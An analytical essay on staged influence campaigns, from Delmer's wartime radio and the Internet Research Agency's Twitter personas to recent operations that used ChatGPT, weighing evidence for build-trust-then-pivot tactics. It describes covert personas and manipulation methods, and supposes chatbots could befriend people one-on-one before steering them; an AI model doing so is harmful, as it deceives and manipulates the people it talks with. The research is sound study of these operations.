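# How influence campaigns win trust with harmless content before steering beliefs, and whether AI can do the same

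## What is a staged influence campaign?

A staged influence campaign is an attempt to sway people that starts by giving them something harmless. In this harmless phase, the operator offers entertainment, news, help or friendship and asks for nothing that serves the hidden aim. At the pivot, the operator begins to use the audience, or its trust, for that aim. Such a campaign is one kind of influence operation, which Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) define in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Propagandists have worked this way on radio and social media, and swindlers do much the same with lonely strangers. Language models, the AI systems that write text and hold conversations, raise the question of whether a machine could do it too, and with far more people at once.

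### Delmer's radio stations

Sefton Delmer, a Berlin-born British journalist, ran secret broadcasts to Germany for the Political Warfare Executive (PWE), Britain's wartime agency for propaganda against the enemy. His station Gustav Siegfried Eins, or GS1, went on the air on 23 May 1941. Its speaker was "Der Chef" ("the Chief"). Rowen (2003) describes the character as a loyal Prussian officer, devoted to Hitler and full of contempt for the Nazi Party officials around him. Der Chef was a persona, an invented identity that an operator speaks through. Peter Seckelmann, a German émigré, played him and recorded the tirades in England. Historians call this black propaganda, meaning propaganda that gives a false origin.

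B., Fleshman and colleagues (2020) use GS1 as the first case in an article on deception and social media, and say it broadcast American jazz, German dance music and sports scores. The archives suggest otherwise. In *Music Goes to War*, a thesis on jazz as wartime propaganda, Studdert (2014) describes GS1 as Der Chef's recorded polemics, which used foul language and invented sex scandals about Nazi officials to draw listeners. Since the attacks themselves attracted the audience, GS1 had no real harmless phase.

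Delmer's later stations added music, after a short trial in 1942. Atlantiksender began broadcasting to U-boat crews in early 1943, and Soldatensender Calais followed that autumn for troops in western Europe. Both posed as stations of the German forces. They played dance records almost without a break, interrupted by news that was often accurate, because Delmer's team had a working teleprinter from the official German news agency. Football results between U-boat crews were included for local colour. The team mixed the damaging items in with this material. Smithsonian magazine's *One of the Allies’ Secret Weapons Against the Nazis Was a 21-Year-Old* describes many of them as small adjustments to the truth, such as reporting that the Allies had advanced a little faster, or that German losses were a little heavier, than was really the case. Rowen says straight German news and events filled 90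 per cent of Atlantiksender's airtime but gives no source for the figure, which can hardly be exact because the station played dance music continually.

Smithsonian magazine gives Delmer's formula for the mix as "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt", an instruction to the staff of the two later stations. B. and colleagues quote a milder version, "Cover, cover, dirt, cover, cover", and attach it to GS1. Both versions alternate the two ingredients, so a soldier who tuned in on the first night could have heard both within the hour. Delmer's stations are therefore good evidence that propagandists used harmless material to carry hostile material, but poor evidence for the more patient strategy of staying harmless for weeks or months before introducing hostile material.

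### Pump and pivot

In this strategy, which B. and colleagues call pump-and-pivot, the operator draws followers in with benign, popular content and then turns to malign influence. During the pump, the operator tries to make the persona part of followers' daily routine by giving them content they want. One way is to be first with local news, a tactic B. and colleagues attribute to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The pivot is easy on social media because users can reinvent an account without notifying its followers. To a follower, it looks as if a different person has started speaking in a trusted stream of information.

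The pump in this account can be a harmless phase, but it also includes mixing facts with falsehoods and playing to a biased audience, so an operation could fit the description without ever having been harmless. B. and colleagues reason from the premise that people give more weight to a source they trust, and did not measure whether the technique works.

They also distinguish building an audience from hijacking one that somebody else has built. Their examples of hijacking involve the press. In the 1960s Czechoslovak intelligence forged a letter from J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, congratulating an agent on helping to overthrow Brazil's government, and newspapers ran the story with little checking. In 2014 CNN reported that fighters loyal to the Islamic State completely controlled the Libyan city of Derna, although at least three militant groups were contesting it.

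Delmer's team did both. On 24 March 1945, after more than a year of building an audience with dance music, they cut into the frequencies of real German stations and broadcast false evacuation orders. A Nazi officer in Westphalia reported "great unrest" among the population. But those listeners believed the orders because they thought they were hearing a German station they trusted, not because of Delmer's music. Success of this kind is not evidence that a harmless phase works. The same caution applies when an operator buys a popular social media account from a stranger. The followers are real, and their trust may be too, but the operator didn't earn either.

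### Four steps, and what would establish each

Investigators already divide operations into phases. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes a "kill chain" of ten links for both influence operations and scams, so called because breaking any one link can disrupt the operation. It includes only behaviour that an investigator can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and leaves out strategic goals. That suits a team that wants to take accounts down, but judging whether a campaign was staged also requires considering the operator's intentions. Four phases are enough for that purpose: the operator makes contact, earns attention or trust, pivots, and exploits what they gained in the earlier steps.

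Contact is the easiest to prove. Platform records, transcripts or saved messages show that an operator tried to reach people outside the operation, though not that anybody listened. Nimmo and Hutchins count such attempts as engagement even when they fail. They give the example of Spamouflage, a Chinese network that sometimes used common hashtags to attract attention but typically got no response from accounts other than its own.

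Attention and trust need different evidence. Repeat visits, subscriptions and replies from real people show attention. Evidence of trust would be people relying on the source, for instance by repeating its reports as fact or taking its advice when that means giving something up. Delmer's audience included both people who trusted the broadcasts and people who didn't, so a count of listeners would not have measured trust. To the PWE's surprise, a group of captured U-boat men believed that their own commander in Paris approved of Atlantiksender. Others suspected that the enemy was involved but tuned in anyway for the music and the news. One jazz fan whom Studdert quotes regarded the stations as "a sort of war cabaret".

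To establish the pivot, an investigator needs a dated record of what the source published before and after it, and good reason to think the same operator controlled the source throughout. Some outward signs help, such as an account deleting much of its old content, but a change of subject is weak evidence by itself because genuine hobby pages also turn political around elections.

The evidence needed to show exploitation depends on what the operator wanted. A transfer of money or a confidential document leaves a trace that someone can find. Opinions change for many reasons, so the only convincing evidence that a campaign changed them is a comparison with similar people it did not reach.

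Real operations may skip a step or never reach the end, and Nimmo and Hutchins make the same allowance for their ten links. This is a particular problem with staged campaigns, because when a platform removes an account during the harmless phase, investigators have only harmless posts and a suspicion about what would have come next.

### One source for many people, or for one

Staged campaigns take two forms. In the broadcast form, one source gathers many followers, as a radio station or a popular page does. The operator hears little from any one follower, but the followers' feelings may still be quite personal. In the summer of 1944 the actress Agnes Bernauer began to appear on Delmer's stations as "Vicky", a sweetheart who sang to the troops and blew them kisses. A German deserter wrote her a letter that reached the studio in February 1945. According to Smithsonian magazine, the writer had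 doubts about the station but did not much mind, as long as Vicky was there and remembered the goodnight kisses. Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond that a follower feels with a media figure who does not know them.

In the personal form, one source befriends one person. An intelligence officer might cultivate a diplomat this way, or an influence operator a journalist. The source can answer questions, remember what the target said last week, and eventually ask for something specific that only this person can give. The drawback for the operator has always been that each target takes up somebody's working hours. Goldstein and colleagues listed one-on-one chatbots among the new tactics that language models might make possible. Because a chatbot doesn't need somebody's working hours for each target, it could conduct the personal form on the scale of a broadcast.

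### Words for influence, and units for its size

Persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them, as when a canvasser explains on the doorstep why a new tax would help the local school. Manipulation gets its result by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as when a seller invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer. In covert persuasion, the persuader hides the intent to persuade. For example, a campaign worker might run a gardening page and praise a candidate there as if the thought had just come up. Everything a covert persuader says about the subject can be true. Delmer's staff had an unofficial motto that they should lie only on purpose, never through carelessness, and much of what they broadcast was true, but they deceived their listeners about who was speaking and why.

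The experiments often use two units. A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages. If agreement with a policy rises from 40% to 45%, it has risen by 5 pp. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers in a group. If answers on a 100-point scale usually fall about 20 points from the average, a shift of 5 points is a quarter of an SD. Researchers use SDs to compare results from studies that used different scales. How much a shift matters depends on the form of the campaign. A shift of 1 pp among a million followers is 10,000 people, which could be valuable to a propagandist, but an operator who has spent three months on one diplomat succeeds only if that diplomat agrees.

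Experiments also differ in how long they last. In a single-session test, a person meets the persuader once, and researchers measure attitudes around that meeting. In a long-horizon test, researchers follow the same person and persuader over days or weeks, and the persuader interacts with the person before trying to change their attitudes.

### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims about a campaign each need separate evidence: that it posted harmless content, that it did so in order to steer people later, and that the steering worked. Even for Delmer's stations, which are unusually well documented, there is less evidence for the second claim than for the first, and least for the third.

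Nobody disputes the harmless content. Several governments monitored the broadcasts, and thousands of pages of transcripts survive.

PWE staff also recorded their intent. In a report of October 1943, which Studdert found in the British archives, they wrote that Atlantiksender was meant to undermine the morale of the German forces, and that its method was to "win the confidence and interest" of the serviceman with informative news and good dance music. David Winton of the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency that supplied much of the music, wrote in a secret memo that entertainment "builds and holds the audience" and puts the troops in the right frame of mind for the subversive material that follows. People who study a network of social media accounts usually have no such documents and must infer intent from behaviour, which is risky because harmless posts can serve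 other purposes. Atlantiksender's dance music, for example, also made a fake German station sound like a real one, and the disguise gave listeners an excuse if an officer walked in.

It is much harder to say whether the steering worked. The PWE's report quoted a British interrogator who had questioned two hundred prisoners in Africa and thought that Atlantiksender already had considerable influence in the German army. In March 1945 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that Allied broadcasts in general were beginning to affect the German people. Other accounts suggest less success. Heinz Mende, a German lieutenant who came across Calais by chance in November 1943, reported enemy "poison" in almost every item to the propaganda ministry but was unsure whose station it was. Studdert thinks the disguise probably did not convince listeners for very long. Many of the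 liveliest stories of success come from Delmer's own memoirs, which Smithsonian magazine treats as a mixture of fact and fiction. None of these witnesses compared soldiers who heard the stations with similar soldiers who did not, and morale had many other reasons to fall because Germany was losing the war.

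## Did Russia's Internet Research Agency win audiences before it steered them?

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a St Petersburg company, owned by the Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose employees posed as ordinary people on social media. *Leaders or Followers?* (Balasubramanian, Bilgic and colleagues, 2022) traces its beginnings to after Vladimir Putin's election in 2012, when the agency hired people to write positive posts on Russian blogs and websites. It later turned to American audiences, and US prosecutors indicted the agency and thirteen Russians for interfering in the 2016 presidential election.

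Most of what outsiders know about the agency's methods comes from Twitter. In October 2018 the company released nearly 10 million tweets from more than 3,800 accounts that it had linked to the agency, masking the names of those with fewer than 5,000 followers. It said little about how it had found them. Facebook and Google's parent company also gave records to a US Senate committee, according to New Knowledge, a firm that analysed the agency's campaign, but researchers have had less public material from those companies. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that analysts of the Senate's data thought the agency mostly reacted to events when it used Twitter and cultivated its themes more carefully on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter may therefore not be the best place to look for evidence that the agency built audiences patiently.

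### Three phases on Twitter

*Engaging with others* (Linvill and Warren, 2020) traces the agency's English-language accounts from 2015 to 2017. Linvill and Warren had already sorted the accounts by persona, and *Talking to Trolls* (Linvill, Warren and Moore, 2021) gives examples of each type. Right trolls posed as nativist Trump supporters, and left trolls posed as liberals, many of them Black activists. News feeds each shared real headlines from one city. Hashtag gamers played word games, such as completing #ThingsILearnedFromCartoons with a joke.

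Linvill and Warren measured how often these accounts replied to or retweeted people outside the agency's network, and how the mix changed as the accounts aged. They describe three phases.

During the introduction, the accounts replied to strangers. A new account has no followers, so replying to someone else's post is one of the few ways to get noticed. Replies to outsiders made up about 15% of the average left or right troll's output at first, and less than 5% by the time it had posted 1,000 tweets. Replying peaked in the autumn of 2015. Right trolls had a second burst in the summer of 2016, after the agency had brought in a new batch of them, which suggests that replying was tied to how new an account was rather than to the date. Linvill and Warren say the accounts replied to prominent users in the communities they wanted to join, though by their own figures these users had fewer followers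 than the people ordinary political tweeters replied to.

The growth phase lasted until about August 2016. The accounts now posted roughly equal numbers of original posts and retweets of outsiders, and their average number of followers rose throughout. The median rose more slowly, especially among left trolls, so a few successful accounts must have gained much of the new following.

The agency's right trolls began amplifying outside accounts in mid-September 2016, and its left trolls began in early October. Retweets of outsiders jumped to over 90% of their output. On 6 October left trolls posted more than on any other day of the campaign. The pattern held until May 2017, when many of the trolls stopped tweeting. By then the agency had amplified more than 100,000 outside accounts, most of them small and sharing the politics of the persona that retweeted them. Linvill and Warren infer that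 the agency had built its accounts to make real people more prominent when they were already saying things that suited it.

Linvill and Warren's study is good evidence that the agency built audiences before it used them most intensively, but it leaves open whether the early content was harmless. The phases they describe look much like contact, attention and exploitation, but they defined them by replies and retweets, not by subject. A right troll that praised Trump in its first week and in its last could therefore pass through all three.

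The hashtag gamers make it harder to read the life cycle as a staged campaign. Their accounts came closest to plain entertainment, and they went through introduction and growth like the others but never reached amplification, the final phase. Their output dwindled during 2017 and stopped in July. The accounts with the clearest amplification phase had political personas.

### Idle accounts and local news

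*Twitterbots*, a 2019 analysis of the Twitter data by the security company Symantec, gives an average gap of 177 days between an account's creation and its first tweet, and treats the delay as a sign of careful planning. It may well be, but the delay wasn't a phase of harmless content, because an account that posts nothing can't win trust. The average is also doubtful. Linvill and Warren consider the creation dates unreliable, since many accounts had sat idle for years before they joined the operation. Even a minority of very old accounts can raise an average considerably.

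The local news feeds are a better candidate for winning an audience first. Symantec found that the agency created most of them between May and August 2014, left them dormant until January 2015, then had them tweet under names such as "New Orleans Online" and "San Jose Daily". Software alone ran 96% of them, copying new posts from blogs. One feed for New York City gathered almost 67,000 followers. These accounts offered a useful service under a false identity, which is what B. and colleagues had in mind when they gave local news as an example of the pump.

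The feeds show no shift from harmless content to steering beliefs. Right and left trolls retweeted them in large numbers in mid-2015, so one of their uses was to supply the partisan personas with material. By August 2016, all but one had stopped tweeting. Symantec suspects a technical cause, because the service that connected the feeds to Twitter was about to close, and says the move to a replacement was complete by December. Some feeds may have come back sooner, but a lapse so close to the November election suggests that the agency had not been saving their local audiences for it.

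### "Tyra Jackson" and other uplifting accounts

Some of the agency's most popular personas specialised in good news. The account Crystal1Johnson claimed to be a Black woman, and its profile described a duty to "promote the positive things that happen in our communities". Symantec counted almost 3.8 million retweets of its posts, the second-highest total among the English-language accounts. Fortune (2017) reported that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, retweeted two of its posts in March 2016, a message about racial tolerance and a tribute to the singer Rihanna. The account also posted far more extreme messages, including one in May 2016. Two friendly tweets in March and a hostile one in May would fit a staged campaign, but three tweets are too few to establish a pattern for an account that posted for much longer than that.

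The best-known example came on 22 August 2019, when an account called @IamTyraJackson posted two pictures of Warrick Dunn, a retired American football player, and described his charity, which builds houses for single mothers. The tweet received almost 290,000 likes, though the account was only a few months old. Dunn's former coach and the rapper Chuck D both shared it. Warren and Linvill call the tweet a Trojan horse in *Here’s what Russia’s 2020 disinformation operations look like*, which first appeared in Rolling Stone in November 2019. They believe that successors to the IRA ran the account and planned to gather followers with inspiring messages, then use that following to spread division and distrust.

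Warren and Linvill inferred the account's pivot from the content and from what the IRA had done before. While "Tyra" posted about Dunn, it and several related accounts also posted about a notorious rape case at Stanford University and about police treatment of Black people in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas tweet got more than 100,000 likes. Dozens of other tweets attacked Joe Biden, then a candidate for the Democratic nomination. Warren and Linvill say that Biden had recently become the group's most frequent target, which would fit a pivot, but they attribute the attacks to the group as a whole and do not set out what "Tyra" posted week by week. On the evidence in the article, the account could just as well have mixed harmless content with propaganda from its first day, as Delmer's stations did.

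The likes are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that a great many people enjoyed a story about a generous footballer. But many of them probably saw it through someone they already followed, and a person can like a tweet without noticing who wrote it.

*IRA in Ghana* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of such accounts that began around June 2019. It was run from Ghana, targeted Black Americans and used a human rights organisation as a front. Facebook attributed it to people associated with the IRA's earlier activity. Some of the Ghanaian staff seem not to have known whom they were working for. The accounts posted about Black pride, beauty and history, with many pictures of women and children, alongside posts about racism and police violence. A handful of uplifting posts went viral. The political posts did less well, and hardly any were about candidates,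 although one called for a Kentucky state senator to be "taken out".

When the platforms removed the network in March 2020, it was nine months old and had about a quarter of a million followers on Instagram, but only 13,500 on Facebook. Nimmo and colleagues judged that most of its posts were still meant to build an audience. This is the closest the published material comes to showing an IRA-linked operation in a harmless phase, and even this network posted political content alongside the harmless posts. The managers' plans for the followers are unknown. Graphika's *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* describes another IRA-linked campaign whose operators cared more about hiding their origins than about gaining followers.

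### Trust through shared politics

The agency also made friends by agreeing with people. In the autumn of 2018 @PoliteMelanie, an account that Warren and Linvill identified as Russian, joked that 55% of conservative Christians in a student poll would disown a child who turned out to be a *homo sapiens*. Nearly 300,000 people liked the tweet. It was friendly to its readers, who were mostly urban and left-wing, but it was also political, because it expressed contempt for conservative Christians.

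Linvill and colleagues measured how well this worked in 2016. They collected about 210,000 tweets that replied to, quoted or named IRA accounts between 8 October and 10 November, and read a random sample of 5,000. Of those they could classify, roughly three quarters supported the persona or its views, and fewer than one in seven attacked them. The "trolls" were mostly talking to people who agreed with them rather than picking fights. However, the sample is heavily skewed towards right trolls, which received almost nine tenths of all the mentions. A single account, TEN_GOP, received well over half.

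The Twitter account TEN_GOP shows that an operator may have little need for a harmless phase. The agency created it in November 2015 to pose as the unofficial voice of Tennessee Republicans. It posted partisan politics, as followers could tell from its name, and its profile carried Trump's campaign slogan as a hashtag. In less than two years it gained nearly 150,000 followers and 6 million retweets. Symantec found that only 1,850 of those retweets came from other accounts in the agency's network.

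Linvill and colleagues also compared each account's growth on days when it received unusually supportive mentions with its growth on days of low support. Right trolls' followings grew 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points faster on the supportive days, but there was no significant link for the other types. The comparison can't show that approval caused the growth, because a well-judged post would produce both. Still, it fits the view that right trolls grew by pleasing people who already shared their politics.

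Linvill and colleagues explain the tactic with a distinction from social psychology. A person first consolidates an identity in a group by using its language and voicing its views, and can then mobilise the group for a particular political goal. An IRA persona could first gain a place among Black activists or Trump supporters and later ask them for something. But followers would trust the persona because it seemed loyal to their cause, and those who were already partisans would need less persuading. The success of such a campaign would therefore be weak evidence that trust gained through recipes or football stories can be used to influence people's politics.

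### The flooding hypothesis

The Twitter data contain a lot of apolitical material, and its timing fits poorly with the idea that it was there only to win an audience. Cirone and Hobbs (2022), in *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, suggest that some of it was there to distract. They start from a tactic that authoritarian governments use at home, which researchers call flooding. Innocuous posts are meant to crowd out the ones that might bring people onto the streets. People working for the Chinese government have answered controversy with posts about Chinese history and inspirational quotations. During the 2014 protests, Venezuela's government filled Twitter with posts unrelated to the opposition's complaints. Cirone and Hobbs asked whether the IRA had done the same to American voters.

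Researchers confirm that the agency used apolitical content to recruit. In 2015, accounts with no clear ideology mentioned users outside the agency at extreme rates, which looks like a large effort to contact Americans and win followers. So far, these findings fit the idea of a staged campaign.

Left and right trolls diverged in the autumn of 2016. Cirone and Hobbs used software to score the wording of the tweets, then paid online workers to label a random sample of 900, half from left trolls and half from right trolls, with three workers labelling each tweet. In this sample, the share of left-troll tweets about politics, social justice or race was 19 percentage points lower in October and November than from June to September (95% confidence interval 10 to 28 points), a drop of about 30%. Tweets about music and videos replaced them. Right trolls showed no such decline. The workers agreed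 with each other only moderately, but the software found the same pattern in the full set of tweets. The pattern also appeared within individual accounts, so the agency had not simply switched one group of accounts off and another on.

In a staged campaign, an operator who had spent a year or more earning the attention of Black and liberal Americans would be expected to use it in the last weeks before the vote. Instead, the left trolls talked less about politics just when the right trolls were at their most political. In the final week, about 35% of right-troll tweets used words such as "vote" or "election", compared with slightly more than 10% of left-troll tweets. If the aim was to help Trump by keeping likely Clinton voters at home, entertaining them might have made more sense than boring them with politics. Direct appeals to boycott the election were rare, and Cirone and Hobbs suggest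 that the agency may have avoided open voter suppression because Twitter was likely to notice it.

But Linvill and Warren also date the start of the left trolls' amplification phase to October 2016, and both studies report a surge in output around then. If total output grew by more than about 43%, the accounts posted more political tweets even with a 30% fall in the political share. A follower might therefore have received more politics from these accounts in October than in August, along with much more music. Whether that distracted anyone depends on what the extra posts pushed out of the follower's feed, which Cirone and Hobbs could not observe.

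They also caution that their data cannot distinguish an attempt to distract from an attempt to displace political posts, and that some of the behaviour may have been unplanned. Some entertaining posts may simply have been a way to make money, since Symantec found what looked like employees earning money on the side through link-shortening services that paid them. Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for sudden surges in the use of a word and checked whose use had surged first. IRA accounts came before other users most often on the election, race and entertainment. Somebody at the agency evidently worked at being early with celebrity news, but the aim could have been either to attract an audience or to distract one.

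The histories of individual accounts could help show whether entertainment was meant to recruit an audience or distract it. If it was meant to recruit, accounts should post entertainment most often while they are new and have few followers, then turn to politics once they have an audience. The accounts that entertained most should also have grown faster. If it was meant to distract, entertainment should peak in established accounts close to a vote or protest, on the side the operator wants to keep quiet, and fade afterwards. The timing and one-sidedness of the 2016 shift favour distraction, although the activity of 2015 favours recruitment. Cirone and Hobbs end their analysis at the election, so it cannot show whether the left trolls later returned to politics.

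Both explanations may be right, since accounts need an audience before they can flood it. In that case the left trolls did pivot in October 2016, but by posting more harmless content. An investigator waiting for friendly accounts to turn political would have been looking for the opposite change.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

Two studies compared people whom the agency's posts reached with people they did not reach. Neither found an effect.

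Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, made use of a survey that they had run for another purpose. It covered 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, and asked them the same questions in October and November 2017. Twitter then supplied the identities of the IRA accounts, which showed who had interacted with one between the two surveys. Interaction included liking or retweeting a post, following an account, and having a friend who mentioned one. The main analysis compared 44 people who did so for the first time that month with 1,106 who did not. There were six outcomes:

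- how warmly people felt about the other party
- whether they would mind having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on a set of political issues
- how many political accounts they followed
- how many of those accounts were on their own side.

None of the six moved significantly.

With only 44 people, an effect would have to be around 0.3 SD to stand out from chance in a simple comparison of groups that size, and most political persuasion is weaker than that. Bail and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had interacted at least once. They again found no detectable effect, even among people who had interacted three or more times, but for this period they had only one measure, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.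 The main study also began after Twitter had suspended many of the IRA's accounts, and a year after the 2016 election, for which the agency is famous.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, did cover the election. They surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016 and again in late October, and asked afterwards how they had voted. They also collected the 1.2 billion tweets posted by the accounts these people followed over the eight months before election day, and searched them for IRA posts. One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month, the average respondent's feed held about 4 IRA posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

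Twitter users with more IRA posts in their feeds did not change their views on eight election issues any differently from other users, or come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships were around 0.05 SD, and for 17 of the 18 outcomes Eady and colleagues could rule out anything larger than 0.2 SD. Their model estimated a drop of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain. The study was observational, and users may not have read every post in their feeds. But it is the strongest evidence available on the 2016 campaign, and it makes a large effect on the average Twitter user unlikely.

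The null result from Eady and colleagues is weaker evidence about staged campaigns. By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposure came through retweets by ordinary users. People who saw an IRA post this way had no history with the persona behind it, so any trust they felt was in the friend who shared it. A test of staging would need to focus on people who chose to follow an IRA account and stayed with it for months. Eady and colleagues found much the same results when they checked whether following at least one such account made a difference, but they did not compare followers of accounts that started out harmless with followers of accounts that were political all along. The null result for the whole campaign is therefore consistent both with a harmless phase that does nothing and with one that works but reached few people.

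Attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure. Linvill and colleagues point out that the agency may have wanted to harden opinions, spread distrust or draw attention to particular issues rather than change anyone's mind. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that reports only a correlation between contact from IRA accounts and later changes in how often users tweeted and in what tone. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

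The clearest sign that the agency used its audiences is that it drew people to political rallies in the United States. It organised rallies on both political sides, and Symantec reports that real people attended them. One account, @March_for_Trump, advertised events 47 times. Only nine other accounts in the network retweeted these advertisements, but most of the retweets came from the agency's most followed or most retweeted personas, so the staff seem to have reserved their largest audiences for promoting events. However, a Trump supporter could attend a Trump rally without changing their mind about anything.

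## How do operations that use AI build credibility today?

The IRA paid people to write its posts, but operators can now have a language model write for them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, can see what operators ask their models to do, and both publish reports on accounts they ban. The reports sometimes describe an operator's own plans, which people who studied the IRA's tweets did not have. But the companies pick the cases they find most notable, and they often shut an operation down before anyone can tell whether it would have found an audience.

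### Borrowed authority

The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI exposed it in August 2026 after investigating ChatGPT accounts that promoted it and very likely operated from Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the institute's website dates from February 2025 and claimed famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked that were linked to these experts, 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, a real research organisation, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. The site also listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denies, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.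 The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

The copied articles were harmless filler. A sound article about migration does not in itself help Russia, but it helped the website look scholarly. The message was in the institute's "sovereignty index", which cast Russia in a favourable light, and in its reports on other countries, which were harshest about governments that criticise Russia's war in Ukraine. One report described France as a safe that somebody had opened and was now selling off in parts. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site and replies to strangers on the newsletter platform Substack, which typically asked them to follow the institute. They did not use it to write the articles or the reports.

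The institute's site published filler alongside its message, and OpenAI describes no period when it published only scholarship. The institute therefore resembles Delmer's mixture of cover and dirt more than a campaign that builds trust with harmless content and then pivots. Its operators also seem to have wanted trust sooner, relying on the names on the page to convince readers who had never heard of the institute on their first visit.

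There is little sign that many readers did. The institute's official accounts had few subscribers, and a typical post got few views. The operation had more success on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. But at least one, the German-language Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), didn't depend on the institute's scholarly image. It routinely criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government, so its followers could see its political slant, much as TEN_GOP's followers could.

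Other operators have gained credibility by publishing in real news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote commentary on African politics. Many of the articles appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The operation's own Facebook pages did much worse, with about 3,000 followers for one and almost none for three new ones. Readers who believed Godsin probably did so because they already trusted the outlets that published him.

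### Straight to politics

The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" made much less effort to look authoritative. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces the operation to a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, the team used ChatGPT to write short comments and make pictures about the data centres that run AI systems. Fake accounts posted these on X next to links to genuine news stories about power prices, claiming that data centres were pushing up ordinary families' electricity bills. OpenAI found little authentic engagement and no evidence that the posts spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts.

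The team knew about the slower approach. One of the internal work reports it had asked ChatGPT to help with, about Facebook, recommended building trustworthy personas with everyday lives. New accounts would establish themselves by posting about lifestyle, current affairs and professional subjects. The team also discussed backup accounts and ways to avoid detection, so the lifestyle posts may have been meant to help the accounts avoid detection as much as to win users' trust. The report is unusually direct evidence that an operator intended to build credibility, but it only shows a plan. The posts that OpenAI matched to the team's work on data centres were on a different platform and were political.

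It is tempting to compare the two operations and conclude that the Burke Institute did better because it built credibility. OpenAI graded both on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories, based on how far an operation's content travels:

- **Category One:** it stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it reaches several platforms but only one community, or several communities on one platform.
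- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media pick it up.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The Burke Institute was rated at the lower end of Category Three. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that the two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report were rated Category One and Category Two. The campaign attacking American tariffs was the One, so Data Center Bandwagon was the Two. CyberScoop also points out that OpenAI is not neutral here, because it wants to build data centres in the United States.

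The two operations are only one category apart, and they differed in much more than credibility. One was Russian and the other Chinese. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) notes that Russia has usually had more success with influence operations abroad, while China has struggled to get engagement there. The Burke operators had their largest followings on Telegram, while the Bandwagon posts were on X. The two operations also wrote about different subjects, for audiences in different countries. Any of these differences could explain the gap. To find out whether building credibility helps, researchers would need to compare many otherwise similar operations, only some of which built credibility first.

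Even then, the scale would show only how far the content had spread. Investigators like the scale because they can apply it without measuring any change in the people an operation targets, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. Neither grade is therefore evidence of influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) would judge influence by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done anyway.

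### News as filler

A fake news outlet needs a steady supply of ordinary stories, and language models are good at producing them. The best-studied example is DC Weekly, a Russian-run site that posed as an American news outlet and published under the names of invented journalists. Its operators used it to pass off made-up stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, as reporting. The best-known story was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it. The rest of the site's content seems to have been there mainly to make the planted stories look credible.

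*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that, they had a language model rewrite stories, many from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the published text sometimes contained notes from the model. One article from the first day included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

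The leaked notes also show that the filler carried political messages. Some of the instructions were to take a cynical tone about the US government and NATO, or to write articles that favoured Trump and the Republicans. A regular reader would have seen a political message every day, even on days with no planted story. If such a reader came to trust DC Weekly, it may have been for the same reason that Trump supporters trusted the IRA's right trolls.

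The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the switch out of this comparison because output had dropped sharply then. The range of subjects also widened, with a statistical measure of how many topics an average article touches rising from 0.29 to 0.45. The site published more about guns and crime, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The wider range may have made the site look more like a professional newspaper, though Wack and colleagues say it could also have been an unintended effect of the new method.

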